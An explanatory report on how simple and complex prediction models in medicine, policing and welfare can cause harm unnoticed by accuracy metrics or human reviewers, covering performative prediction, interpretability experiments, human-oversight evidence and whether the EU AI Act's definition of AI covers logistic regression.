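For a model that gives only two predictions, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Following the model causes 100 more deaths, yet its AUROC rises because the patients it ranked lowest now die more often.

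The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment and one yes-or-no feature. Doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, the new rule treats only one of the two groups defined by the feature, and the mix of patients stays the same. If doctors reserve the treatment for patients with a good prognosis and the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse, the AUROC can't fall. The model does harm if the group that loses treatment would have benefited from it.

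These conditions do not depend on the model's accuracy on past data or on its functional form. A good external validation therefore offers no protection, and a neural network that ranked the two groups in the same order would lead to the same decisions and the same deaths.

van Amsterdam and colleagues used no patient data. They did run numerical experiments, in which harmful models with rising AUROCs appeared at ordinary treatment effects, sometimes with increases of more than 0.1. The kind of decision they describe is also real. Doctors use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer partly to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook. Whether that harms anyone depends on how much those patients would have gained from treatment.

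### A useful model whose score falls

The opposite happens when a warning prevents the outcome. Suppose a model separates 500 people with a 40% risk of a heart attack from 500 with a 10% risk, and nobody is yet taking a preventive drug. There are 250 heart attacks, 200 of them in the high-risk group, and the model's AUROC is 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group the drug, which lowers their risk to 15%. Heart attacks drop to 125, but the AUROC falls to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUROC might withdraw it.

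A change in AUROC therefore means little unless the hospital also knows whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now. In the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues work out every combination:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
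| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

They suggest that this could offer a new way to interpret poor results such as those of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan. This problem differs from the leakage in the same model, where doctors' orders changed the inputs rather than the outcome.

Calibration (whether predicted risks match actual rates) is more informative. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast tumors but only 20% of those patients survived, so a routine check would show that something had changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, its use has not changed anyone's outcome, so a useful model should become miscalibrated.

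The best test is to give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others, then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is cheaper, but other changes at the hospital can distort the result.

### Retraining on the model's own effects

Hospitals often respond to miscalibration by retraining the model on recent data. In the radiotherapy example, the new model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast tumors. The hospital would keep refusing them treatment, so the next round of data would match the prediction. The model would now be well calibrated, and the 100 extra deaths would no longer appear as an error.

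*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) gives a general theory of such cases. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the data later used to test it. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce yields the same model, as happens with the retrained radiotherapy model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that a stable model can still predict much less well than the best available model, apart from any harm to patients.

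Retraining may also never produce stable predictions. Suppose the hospital gives the heart drug to anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. The drug works, so retraining lowers the high-risk group's predicted risk from 40% to 15%, and doctors stop prescribing it. The heart attacks return, the next model predicts 40% again, and the cycle repeats. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend predicting what would happen to each patient with and without treatment.

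Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and the data change only gradually as the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. The heart example fails the last one, because a small change in prediction around 20% switches treatment on or off for 500 people.

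The class of model matters here because a simple model is easier to prove stable. A penalized logistic regression, for example, has a bowl-shaped error, which a neural network usually lacks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) adapts the theory by making the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. In the radiotherapy example, however, a stable model would only keep causing the same harm.

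*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) separates the effect of first deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. Deployment causes all 100 extra deaths in the radiotherapy example, so they would occur even if the model were never updated. In the heart example, deployment prevents 125 heart attacks, but the first retraining reverses that reduction.

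It is less clear whether frequent retraining makes loops faster. The Baltimore simulation updated every method daily, so it doesn't show the effect of slower schedules. In the urn model without expiring records, frequency makes little difference. After the first year, district B would have 3.1% more records than district A if the police reset the split between them daily, and 2.7% more if they reset it yearly. How quickly old records expire matters much more, because a model that loses them quickly soon has little to learn from except the results of its own recent patrols.

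Being adaptive is also different from being complex. PredPol produces new forecasts every day from a short formula, while a hospital can leave a neural network unchanged for years. A rule for models that keep learning would cover PredPol but miss a radiotherapy model that harms patients without ever being updated.

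## Whether people catch the errors of a model they can read

Any doctor could read the radiotherapy model, which uses one measurement and one threshold. In experiments, however, seeing a model's formula has rarely helped people use it better, and has sometimes led them to miss more of its large mistakes. This matters because the main reason to exempt simple models from review is that people can inspect them and correct their mistakes. The American exemption for some medical software relies on the same idea, since it covers products whose reasoning a clinician can check.

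### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models people can understand instead of black boxes with explanations attached. She defines a black box as a model that is either too complicated to understand or secret, so even a short formula is a black box if it is kept secret.

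An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is wrong. The second model can also match the first one's outputs while using different variables. Race is correlated with age and criminal record, so an explanation based on race could match a recidivism score quite well even if the score ignored race.

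People put up with these problems because they assume that a readable model would be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as age or past convictions. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results and correcting mistakes they found in the data. Rudin also suggests that accurate, readable models may be common, because limited data usually allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of them probably includes a readable one. Finding it can take a lot of computation and expert work.

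Models with fewer inputs also give staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If staff enter each answer wrongly 1% of the time, 73% of questionnaires with 130 items will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of those with three items. Rudin applies this argument to COMPAS, but it is weaker than it looks there because the score may not use most of the questionnaire. If the score used only 26 items, 23% of questionnaires would have a mistake in at least one of them.

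In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a readable model was slightly less accurate than a black box. The readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, had an AUROC of 0.900, compared with 0.917 for the black box. A predictor built only from explanations of the black box reached 0.895. The paper concludes that an accurate black box with explanations performed well. This doesn't refute Rudin, who denies only that readable models must be less accurate, but it shows that they sometimes are.

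Rudin proposes that the law forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are. Both proposals favor simple models, but neither implies that a simple model needs no review. Exempting simple models from review also assumes that somebody will notice when one is wrong.

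### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice the errors of a model they can read, in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

In the first, 1,250 participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and four of the five groups also had help from a linear regression. The regression used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. The two versions were about equally accurate and gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test apartments, so any difference between these four groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

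Participants practiced on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves.

The last two apartments were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Anyone who looked at the coefficients could have worked out why.

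Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people with the hidden eight-input version, although they would have done better by accepting its predictions. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

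| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to the national median | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants got a warning that an apartment was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

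The researchers suspect that a display full of numbers distracts people from the odd features of the case. Guessing the model's price first may also have pulled participants' own estimates toward it. The fourth experiment dropped that step, and the harm remained among people who got no warning, so distraction seems the better explanation. In an unplanned analysis of the first two experiments, the group that saw all eight coefficients also made the worst estimates for ordinary apartments.

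The participants were laypeople doing one unfamiliar task for a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, and a loan officer with years of experience might do better. The harm from seeing the formula was also easy to remove. But seeing the formula did not help people correct the model's large mistakes in any of the four experiments, and an exemption for simple models assumes that it does.

### Newer tests on bicycle rentals

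A German team ran two newer experiments with a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The team offered them a model whose predictions were off by about 80 bicycles on average, and showed about half of them charts of how each input affected those predictions.

Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those with the charts used it, compared with 60% of those without. Across the whole study, average errors were 109 with the charts and 116 without. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed almost 1,300 people to detect one reliably.

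Letting people adjust the prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. But people were not good at correcting the model. Participants who could change its predictions freely had an average error of 100, which was worse than the model's own.

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, report a more encouraging result. They deliberately trained a readable model on too little data, so that it made implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong wind. The 42 participants averaged an error of 99, compared with the model's 121. They also identified the model's faulty regions 33% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

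The study shows that people can correct a readable model in favorable conditions. The participants knew that the model was flawed, and they had practiced with feedback on sixteen cases, half of which were chosen because the model did badly on them. No group worked with a hidden version of the model, so we can't tell whether the charts helped or whether common sense and feedback would have been enough. Better training data would also have helped more than the participants did. Across the whole dataset, full training reduced the model's error from about 130 to about 80.

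People did better in these studies under conditions that an office can arrange for any model. The office can ask staff for their own judgment before showing them a score, warn them about unusual cases, and tell them later how their decisions turned out.

### When a regulator should allow a complex model

A regulator can also look for errors that users miss. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask whether a regulator should require a simple model that it can read completely, or allow a complex one and check a summary of it. In their theory, a lender builds a credit score to predict repayment as accurately as possible. The regulator also wants, for example, similar scores for minority and other applicants, but can't take in every detail of a complex model.

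It sees an explanation instead, which here means a regression of the model's predictions on a few chosen variables. The regulator sets the coefficients in that regression and the lender decides everything else. When the two want different scores for the same applicants, allowing the complex model is better for the regulator if:

unexplained part of (lender's ideal score − regulator's ideal score) < unexplained part of regulator's ideal score

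The unexplained part is the average squared error that remains after a regression on a few variables. Suppose a lender and a regulator disagree only about home-equity credit lines. The lender counts them in an applicant's favor, while the regulator, worried about a recession, counts them against. One variable describes the whole disagreement, so the unexplained part is zero. The regulator can fix that variable's coefficient and let the lender use hundreds of other facts. Requiring a five-variable model could also settle the disagreement, but it would discard much of the information about who will repay.

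The choice of variables matters too. Many explanation tools are designed to summarize a model's overall behavior, while a targeted explanation uses the variables most closely related to the disagreement. If the regulator is concerned about minority applicants, it uses the variables that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority.

The researchers tried this on about 300,000 American credit files with 518 variables. The complex model used gradient-boosted trees, and the simple one was a linear regression on five variables. The lender approved anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85%.

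| Model | Gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general explanation | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explanation | About 0 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, lender's choice | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple, regulator's choice | 1.0 points | 0.1142 |

With a targeted explanation, the complex model had a smaller approval gap than either simple model and predicted repayment more accurately. In a second test, where the regulator cared about errors during a recession, the complex model with a targeted explanation again did better than the regulator's preferred simple model.

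This result assumes that the regulator knows how the data are distributed and exactly where its aims differ from the lender's. It also assumes that the regulator can calculate the explanation from the real model, so the lender can't supply a misleading one. Checking for racial gaps requires data on race, which Blattner and colleagues had to infer from names and addresses. The Dutch student-grant agency had no comparable data of its own.

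A targeted explanation also reveals only the problem the regulator thought to look for. Even under the theory, the simple model can be the better choice if the disagreement is large or hard to describe with a few variables. A regression with five inputs is also a weak competitor, since Rudin's idea of a readable model allows many more terms and curved effects.

The theory also implies that if a vendor and a hospital differ only in which patients they serve, a sufficiently flexible model suits both, while a simple one may not. This assumes that data are plentiful and that the same measurements indicate the same risk everywhere. The second assumption is doubtful, given how much the sepsis models' performance varied between hospitals.

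### What human oversight achieves

Many laws rely on the person who receives the score to catch its errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasize that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

An agency can escape the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without really checking it. Discretion to override the algorithm gives people a more substantial role, but most of the evidence suggests that they use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants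 with the same score. None of the policies defines meaningful input, but they suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm. Green cites the apartment experiments as evidence that such understanding may not help.

Catching a model's errors is also hard because agencies adopt algorithms that they expect to predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to recognize when the algorithm is wrong. Staff sometimes succeed, as when child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a screening tool.

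Green also objects that oversight rules protect the officials who choose a bad system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. These requirements would apply to high-stakes decisions whatever the type of model.

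Newer evidence mostly supports Green's doubts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from a fair one. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate.

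The evidence from courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial of a pretrial risk score in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which judges frequently overrode algorithmic advice. In one study, some judges did better than the algorithm. In another, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted whether the judge departed from the advice, so judges were probably not just correcting its mistakes. Much of this research is weak. One group of reviewers judged more than half the studies they examined to be at serious risk of bias.

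The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also warns that merely including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes.

### Expert audits and daily use

In the apartment study, the readable model clearly helped the researchers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the unusual apartments. With a black box, they would have needed much more analysis. The researchers were looking for a weakness and could invent an apartment to expose it, while participants who saw the same coefficients were trying to price one apartment after another.

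Data on outcomes also helps experts find errors and measure their effects. A judge who sees one defendant's COMPAS score can't see the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found by comparing thousands of scores with later arrests. Any doctor could read the race multiplier in the kidney equations, but researchers needed patients' records to estimate how long it delayed access to the transplant list.

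Readability makes this kind of audit easier, which is a good reason to prefer a simple model when it is accurate enough. It is also reasonable to require agencies to publish a readable formula and test it on past cases. But readability is most useful in audits, so if the law exempts simple models from them, most of that benefit is lost and only people who see one case at a time are left to catch the errors.

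## The EU AI Act and whether logistic regression counts as AI

In Europe, whether simple models are exempt from audits may depend on the legal definition of an AI system. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires organisations to test, document and oversee high-risk systems. These duties apply only to software that counts as an AI system, while separate rules cover general-purpose AI models. A neural network clearly counts, but readers of the same official guidance have reached opposite conclusions about logistic regression.

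### A definition that depends on inference

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the AI Act's definition into seven elements. An AI system runs on machines, works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, has explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, produces outputs such as predictions or decisions, and can influence its surroundings through them.

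Most of these elements exclude almost nothing. Adaptiveness is optional, so a model with fixed coefficients can still qualify. Software has enough autonomy if it works out the result itself, even when a person types in every input. Unlike deployment autonomy, this does not depend on whether anyone checks the result before it takes effect.

The Act separates AI from other software mainly by its ability to infer. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, distinguishes AI from "simpler traditional software systems" and excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It lists two kinds of technique that allow a system to infer, machine learning and reasoning from knowledge that experts have encoded.

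According to the guidelines, the inference can take place while developers are building the system. That timing fits a regression, whose software works out the coefficients from past data and then applies them unchanged to each new case. The guidelines also describe supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and applies what it has learned to new ones. Their example is a spam filter trained on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. A regression trained on patients marked as readmitted or not readmitted learns in the same way, so it seems to count as AI before the exclusions are considered.

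### What the guidelines exclude

| Paragraphs | Type of system outside the definition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 42–45 | Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation | Faster weather simulations, allocation of satellite bandwidth |
| 46–47 | Basic data processing with fixed rules, and descriptive statistics | Database filters, ordinary spreadsheets, sales dashboards |
| 48 | Classical heuristics | A chess program that scores positions by preset rules |
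| 49–51 | Simple prediction | Last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast |

Most of the dispute is about one sentence in paragraph 42. The sentence excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Optimisation means finding the values that make some quantity as large or as small as possible. Fitting a regression is an example, since the software looks for the coefficients that give the smallest error.

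Those words could mean either that a regression is itself an excluded system or that it is one of the methods that an excluded system speeds up. On the second reading, the sentence excludes a tool that helps a bank fit its credit model faster, but not the credit model itself. The next sentence favours the first reading, because it says that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. The examples favour the second, because they are about faster computation and the use of resources such as bandwidth, and none involves a decision about a person.

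Paragraph 49 excludes any system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. The examples that follow are all averages or similarly trivial forecasts, which serve as baselines for better models. A regression with several inputs does more, because it gives different people different predictions.

If "basic statistical learning rule" did include regression, the exclusion would cover much more than regression, because the paragraph applies to any system whose performance a basic rule could achieve, whatever model the vendor uses. In the recidivism studies, a regression with two inputs was about as accurate as COMPAS, and boosted trees were only slightly better than a regression. The seller of a recidivism tool with thousands of trees could argue that the tool was exempt because it performed no better than a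 basic rule, while a seller whose more complex model made better predictions would have to comply. This is a good reason to read the paragraph as covering only averages and similar baselines.

The line between fixed rules and expert systems is also unclear. Paragraph 46 excludes software that follows rules set by people, and paragraph 48 excludes the chess program. Paragraph 39 includes early expert systems for medical diagnosis, although people wrote their rules too. The difference may be that the expert systems combined rules to reach a conclusion, but a chess program also searches through many possible moves before choosing one.

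Paragraph 61 of the guidelines states that whether a system counts as AI should depend on its "specific architecture and functionality" and on all seven elements of the definition, and paragraph 62 rules out exhaustive lists. A system's resemblance to one of the examples is therefore not enough to decide the question. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

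### Opposite readings of the same sentence

The guidelines first appeared in February 2025, and the formal version followed in July with the disputed sentence unchanged. The trade press read that sentence as an exclusion. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU’s definition of AI system* that the definition excluded systems based on logistic regression, as banks and others in finance had asked.

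Data Protection Report, a law-firm blog, was more cautious, writing that regression methods "could fall out of scope". Lenders use these methods to score consumers, and insurers use them to price life and health cover, so excluding them would remove many otherwise high-risk systems from the Act's scope. The blog suggests that the Act may be aimed at new technologies with poorly understood risks, which would explain the exemption for long-established methods. It also warns that the examples have no obvious logic and that courts and regulators might not follow them.

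The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that paragraph 42 excludes regression only in the context of optimisation, and that a regression used to decide who is eligible for benefits is covered. It relies partly on paragraph 45, which contrasts improvements in computing performance with adjustments to a "decision making" model. This argument is weak because most regressions do not adjust anything once they are in use.

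ICCL's argument from recital 12 is stronger. According to the recital, a system goes beyond basic data processing by "enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so any one of the three should be enough. Estimating coefficients from data is a form of learning, and guidelines cannot override the Act. ICCL also objects to paragraph 42's suggestion that many years of established use may indicate basic data processing. The race multiplier stayed in standard kidney equations for 22 years, so long use is a poor sign of safety.

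### A test on a real regression

*The EU AI Act Definition of AI System* (Villalobos-Quesada, August 2026) is the most careful attempt to apply the definition to a regression. It turns the definition's seven elements into questions and answers them for SPIDeRR, a system that estimates a person's chance of having certain rheumatic diseases. Patients or doctors fill in an online questionnaire about symptoms, basic demographics and past diagnoses. Researchers chose the inputs, and software estimated the coefficients. The system is not yet in use, and its coefficients will stay fixed once it is.

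SPIDeRR easily meets four of the elements, since it runs on machines, has an objective, produces a prediction and can influence a patient's care. But tax calculators and appointment schedulers meet those too. SPIDeRR does not adapt after deployment. The remaining elements are autonomy and inference. Both were present when the software estimated the coefficients, but they will be very limited or absent in use, since anyone could do the final calculation by hand.

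Villalobos-Quesada concludes that it is hard to establish definitively whether SPIDeRR is an AI system. The Act sets no minimum for autonomy or inference and does not explain how to weigh a system's development against its use. Because the Act regulates products that reach the market, there is reason to give more weight to how they behave in use. If a little inference during development is enough to make software an AI system, the Act may cover a wide range of simple statistical software, although recital 12 was meant to narrow its scope.

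She nevertheless agrees with ICCL on the main point about paragraph 42. She thinks the sentence probably refers to systems that speed up regression calculations, so it probably doesn't exclude regressions directly. She finds paragraph 49 hard to apply because the Commission has not defined the level of performance that would exclude a system.

The guidelines resolve some of these doubts. Adaptiveness is optional, the elements do not all have to be present in both development and use, and software that turns typed answers into a prediction has some autonomy. The main remaining obstacle for SPIDeRR is the vague wording of paragraph 49. The Act is probably best read as covering a regression fitted to data and used on people, but a court could accept a company's argument that it does not.

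### The case for a narrow definition

Industry groups objected to covering regression well before the guidelines were published. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021), published by the Center for Data Innovation, criticised the first draft of the Act, which defined AI partly by a list of techniques. The list included "statistical approaches", so even software with a basic linear regression qualified.

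Their examples include a spreadsheet macro that a school uses to check whether applicants' postcodes are in its catchment area, and a website that tells job applicants that they lack a licence the job requires. Both would have been high-risk AI under the draft. They estimate that building the necessary compliance systems from scratch would cost a company up to €400,000, and argue that small developers might leave the market and public bodies might keep using older methods.

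The centre also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years. The Commission replied that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Barczentewicz and Mueller point out that this share depends on the definitions.

The final Act dropped the list of techniques, and recital 12 now excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. The postcode macro would therefore probably be exempt today. Regression did not get such a clear exemption, and the uncertainty creates problems. Villalobos-Quesada reports that her research group has already seen overly cautious interpretations in practice. Regulators in different countries could also classify the same model differently.

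These are good reasons to keep the duties light for harmless tools, but weaker reasons to exempt a type of model. The website is harmless mainly because of its task, telling people about a legal requirement. The stakes for applicants would hardly change if it did this with a neural network, but they would be much higher if a bank used a simple regression to refuse mortgages.

A better argument for a narrow definition is that complex AI brings risks that older laws did not foresee. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, lists risks inherent to AI systems: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack, and lack of transparency. Unpredictable behaviour is more typical of complex models, but simple models can have several of the other problems too. The Dutch student-grant profile was biased, Epic's first sepsis model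 was inaccurate, and COMPAS is secret.

### How the text sorts four models

The systems in the table are not all European, but they show how the definition would treat models of each kind.

| Model | Source of its numbers | Main paragraphs | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made profile, such as DUO's for student grants | Officials' experience | 46 and 48, against 39 | Probably not AI |
| Averaging rule, such as Robodebt's | None, only fixed arithmetic | 46 | Not AI |
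| Fitted logistic regression, such as the first sepsis model | Past cases | 33, against 42 and 49 | Disputed, probably AI |
| Boosted trees, such as Rotterdam's | Past cases | 33 | AI |

The averaging rule is the easiest to classify, because people set every step in advance. The trees are nearly as easy, unless a vendor succeeds with the performance argument from paragraph 49.

DUO's profile is harder to classify. An agency could call it a set of fixed rules, because officials chose the factors and points. A student's lawyer could reply that it encodes the knowledge of experienced fraud investigators, much as a medical expert system encodes that of doctors. The agency probably has the better argument, since the profile is a short calculation with no reasoning from one rule to another.

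Whether a system counts as AI under the Act can depend more on where its numbers came from than on the model itself. If DUO had used software to estimate the same factors and points from past investigations, there would be a much stronger case for calling the profile AI, even though every student would still get the same score and the same chance of a home visit.

The kidney equations are similarly hard to classify. A regulator could call them machine learning because researchers estimated the coefficients from patients' data, or fixed arithmetic because a laboratory's software only applies the published formula. The equations' long use would also count against treating them as AI under paragraph 42.

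### High-risk uses as a second filter

Most AI systems face no duties under the Act. Apart from outright bans, the strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds of high-risk system. The first kind includes products that must undergo an outside safety assessment and safety components of such products. The second kind includes systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III.

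The list covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness and AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them (European Union, 2024). Benefits are included because, according to *Recital 58*, people who apply for or receive them usually depend on them and are in a vulnerable position. The recital mentions social security, housing assistance and support after the loss of a job, but not student grants. Even if DUO's profile were AI, it would therefore be debatable whether it belongs in this category.

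The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change the system's purpose. This is sensible, given how often people fail to catch a model's errors. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* lists exemptions for minor roles, such as narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that a person has already completed, but a score that ranks people for fraud checks would be hard to describe as either.

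For the high-risk rules to apply, a system must first meet the Act's definition of AI and then fall under one of the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that "not every software application or automated decision-making system" is covered. A European agency that copied Robodebt would be reclaiming benefits from people who had lost their jobs, which is a listed use, but the high-risk rules would not apply because an averaging rule is not AI. The rules probably would apply if the agency used boosted trees to choose whom to investigate.

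For this reason, Data Protection Report advises companies to look first at what a tool is for, and to consider the Act's definition of AI only if that use is on the list. This saves work and focuses attention on the tools that could do the most harm. The order of the checks doesn't change the legal result for a simple tool with a high-risk use.

### Later dates and an exemption for older systems

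The 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for the listed uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union said it postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. As of December 2026, no organisation has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, whatever type of model it uses.

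Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. If a bank puts a credit score into service in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the rules will not cover it, but they would cover the same score immediately if the bank introduced it in January 2028, provided that the score counts as AI. A vendor that has lawfully sold even one copy of a product before the deadline can keep selling the same design to new customers afterward without meeting the rules.

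The exemption is more limited in the public sector. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A welfare office therefore could not keep using an old regression indefinitely without complying, but a private lender could.

This arrangement spares organisations from redoing old systems that may work well. It also favours models that don't change, and a fixed formula can remain in use for decades while the population it is applied to changes.

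### Newer guidance and court cases

The 2026 amendment left the definition of an AI system unchanged. It added a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, including one for machine learning on "structured data" (data arranged in tables). A fitted regression would fall under that code if it counts as AI, but the codes show only what an assessor is competent to examine, so they do not determine whether a regression counts as AI.

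The May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems refer readers to the 2025 guidelines for the definition of an AI system. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

A ruling from the Court of Justice would carry more weight, and a court in Sofia has sent it two sets of questions. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a dispute between a telecoms company and a customer who had not paid his bills. The customer argues that the company's automatic fee calculation gives him rights under the Act's article on explaining individual decisions. If the court addresses whether such a calculation is AI, its answer would be more useful for classifying averaging rules than regressions.

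The other case is about an expert's report in a lawsuit between two insurers. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, the expert used software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The Sofia court asks whether such a program can be high-risk AI when a judge relies on the report. Automation and AI are alternatives in that wording, so the Court of Justice could use the case to explain the difference. However, none of the ten questions mentions regression, and the Court of Justice could answer them all without deciding whether a model like SPIDeRR is covered.

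## Rules triggered by use and effect instead of model type

The EU's AI Act covers software only if it counts as AI, and then regulates it according to its use. Several other rules apply whether or not a tool is AI, for example when a hospital uses it to care for patients, a lender relies on its score, or a government department uses it to decide a claim. Such rules can cover tools as simple as a flowchart or a spreadsheet, so institutions have far more tools to check.

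### The Section 1557 rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule defines these as any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method or technology that supports clinical decision-making, according to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. It therefore covers paper checklists as well as neural networks. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists flowcharts, formulas, equations and calculators among HHS's own examples.

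The rule, *45 C.F.R. § 92.210*, starts with a general ban on discriminating through such tools. Hospitals also have an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of the six protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify. They had to comply by May 1, 2025.

The race multiplier in the kidney equations is the clearest case the rule would have caught. In *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, La Cava, Cohen and Aysola accept this but argue that the duty to identify tools targets the wrong ones, because many biased tools use no protected characteristic. One of their examples is the care-management score that predicted costs without using race.

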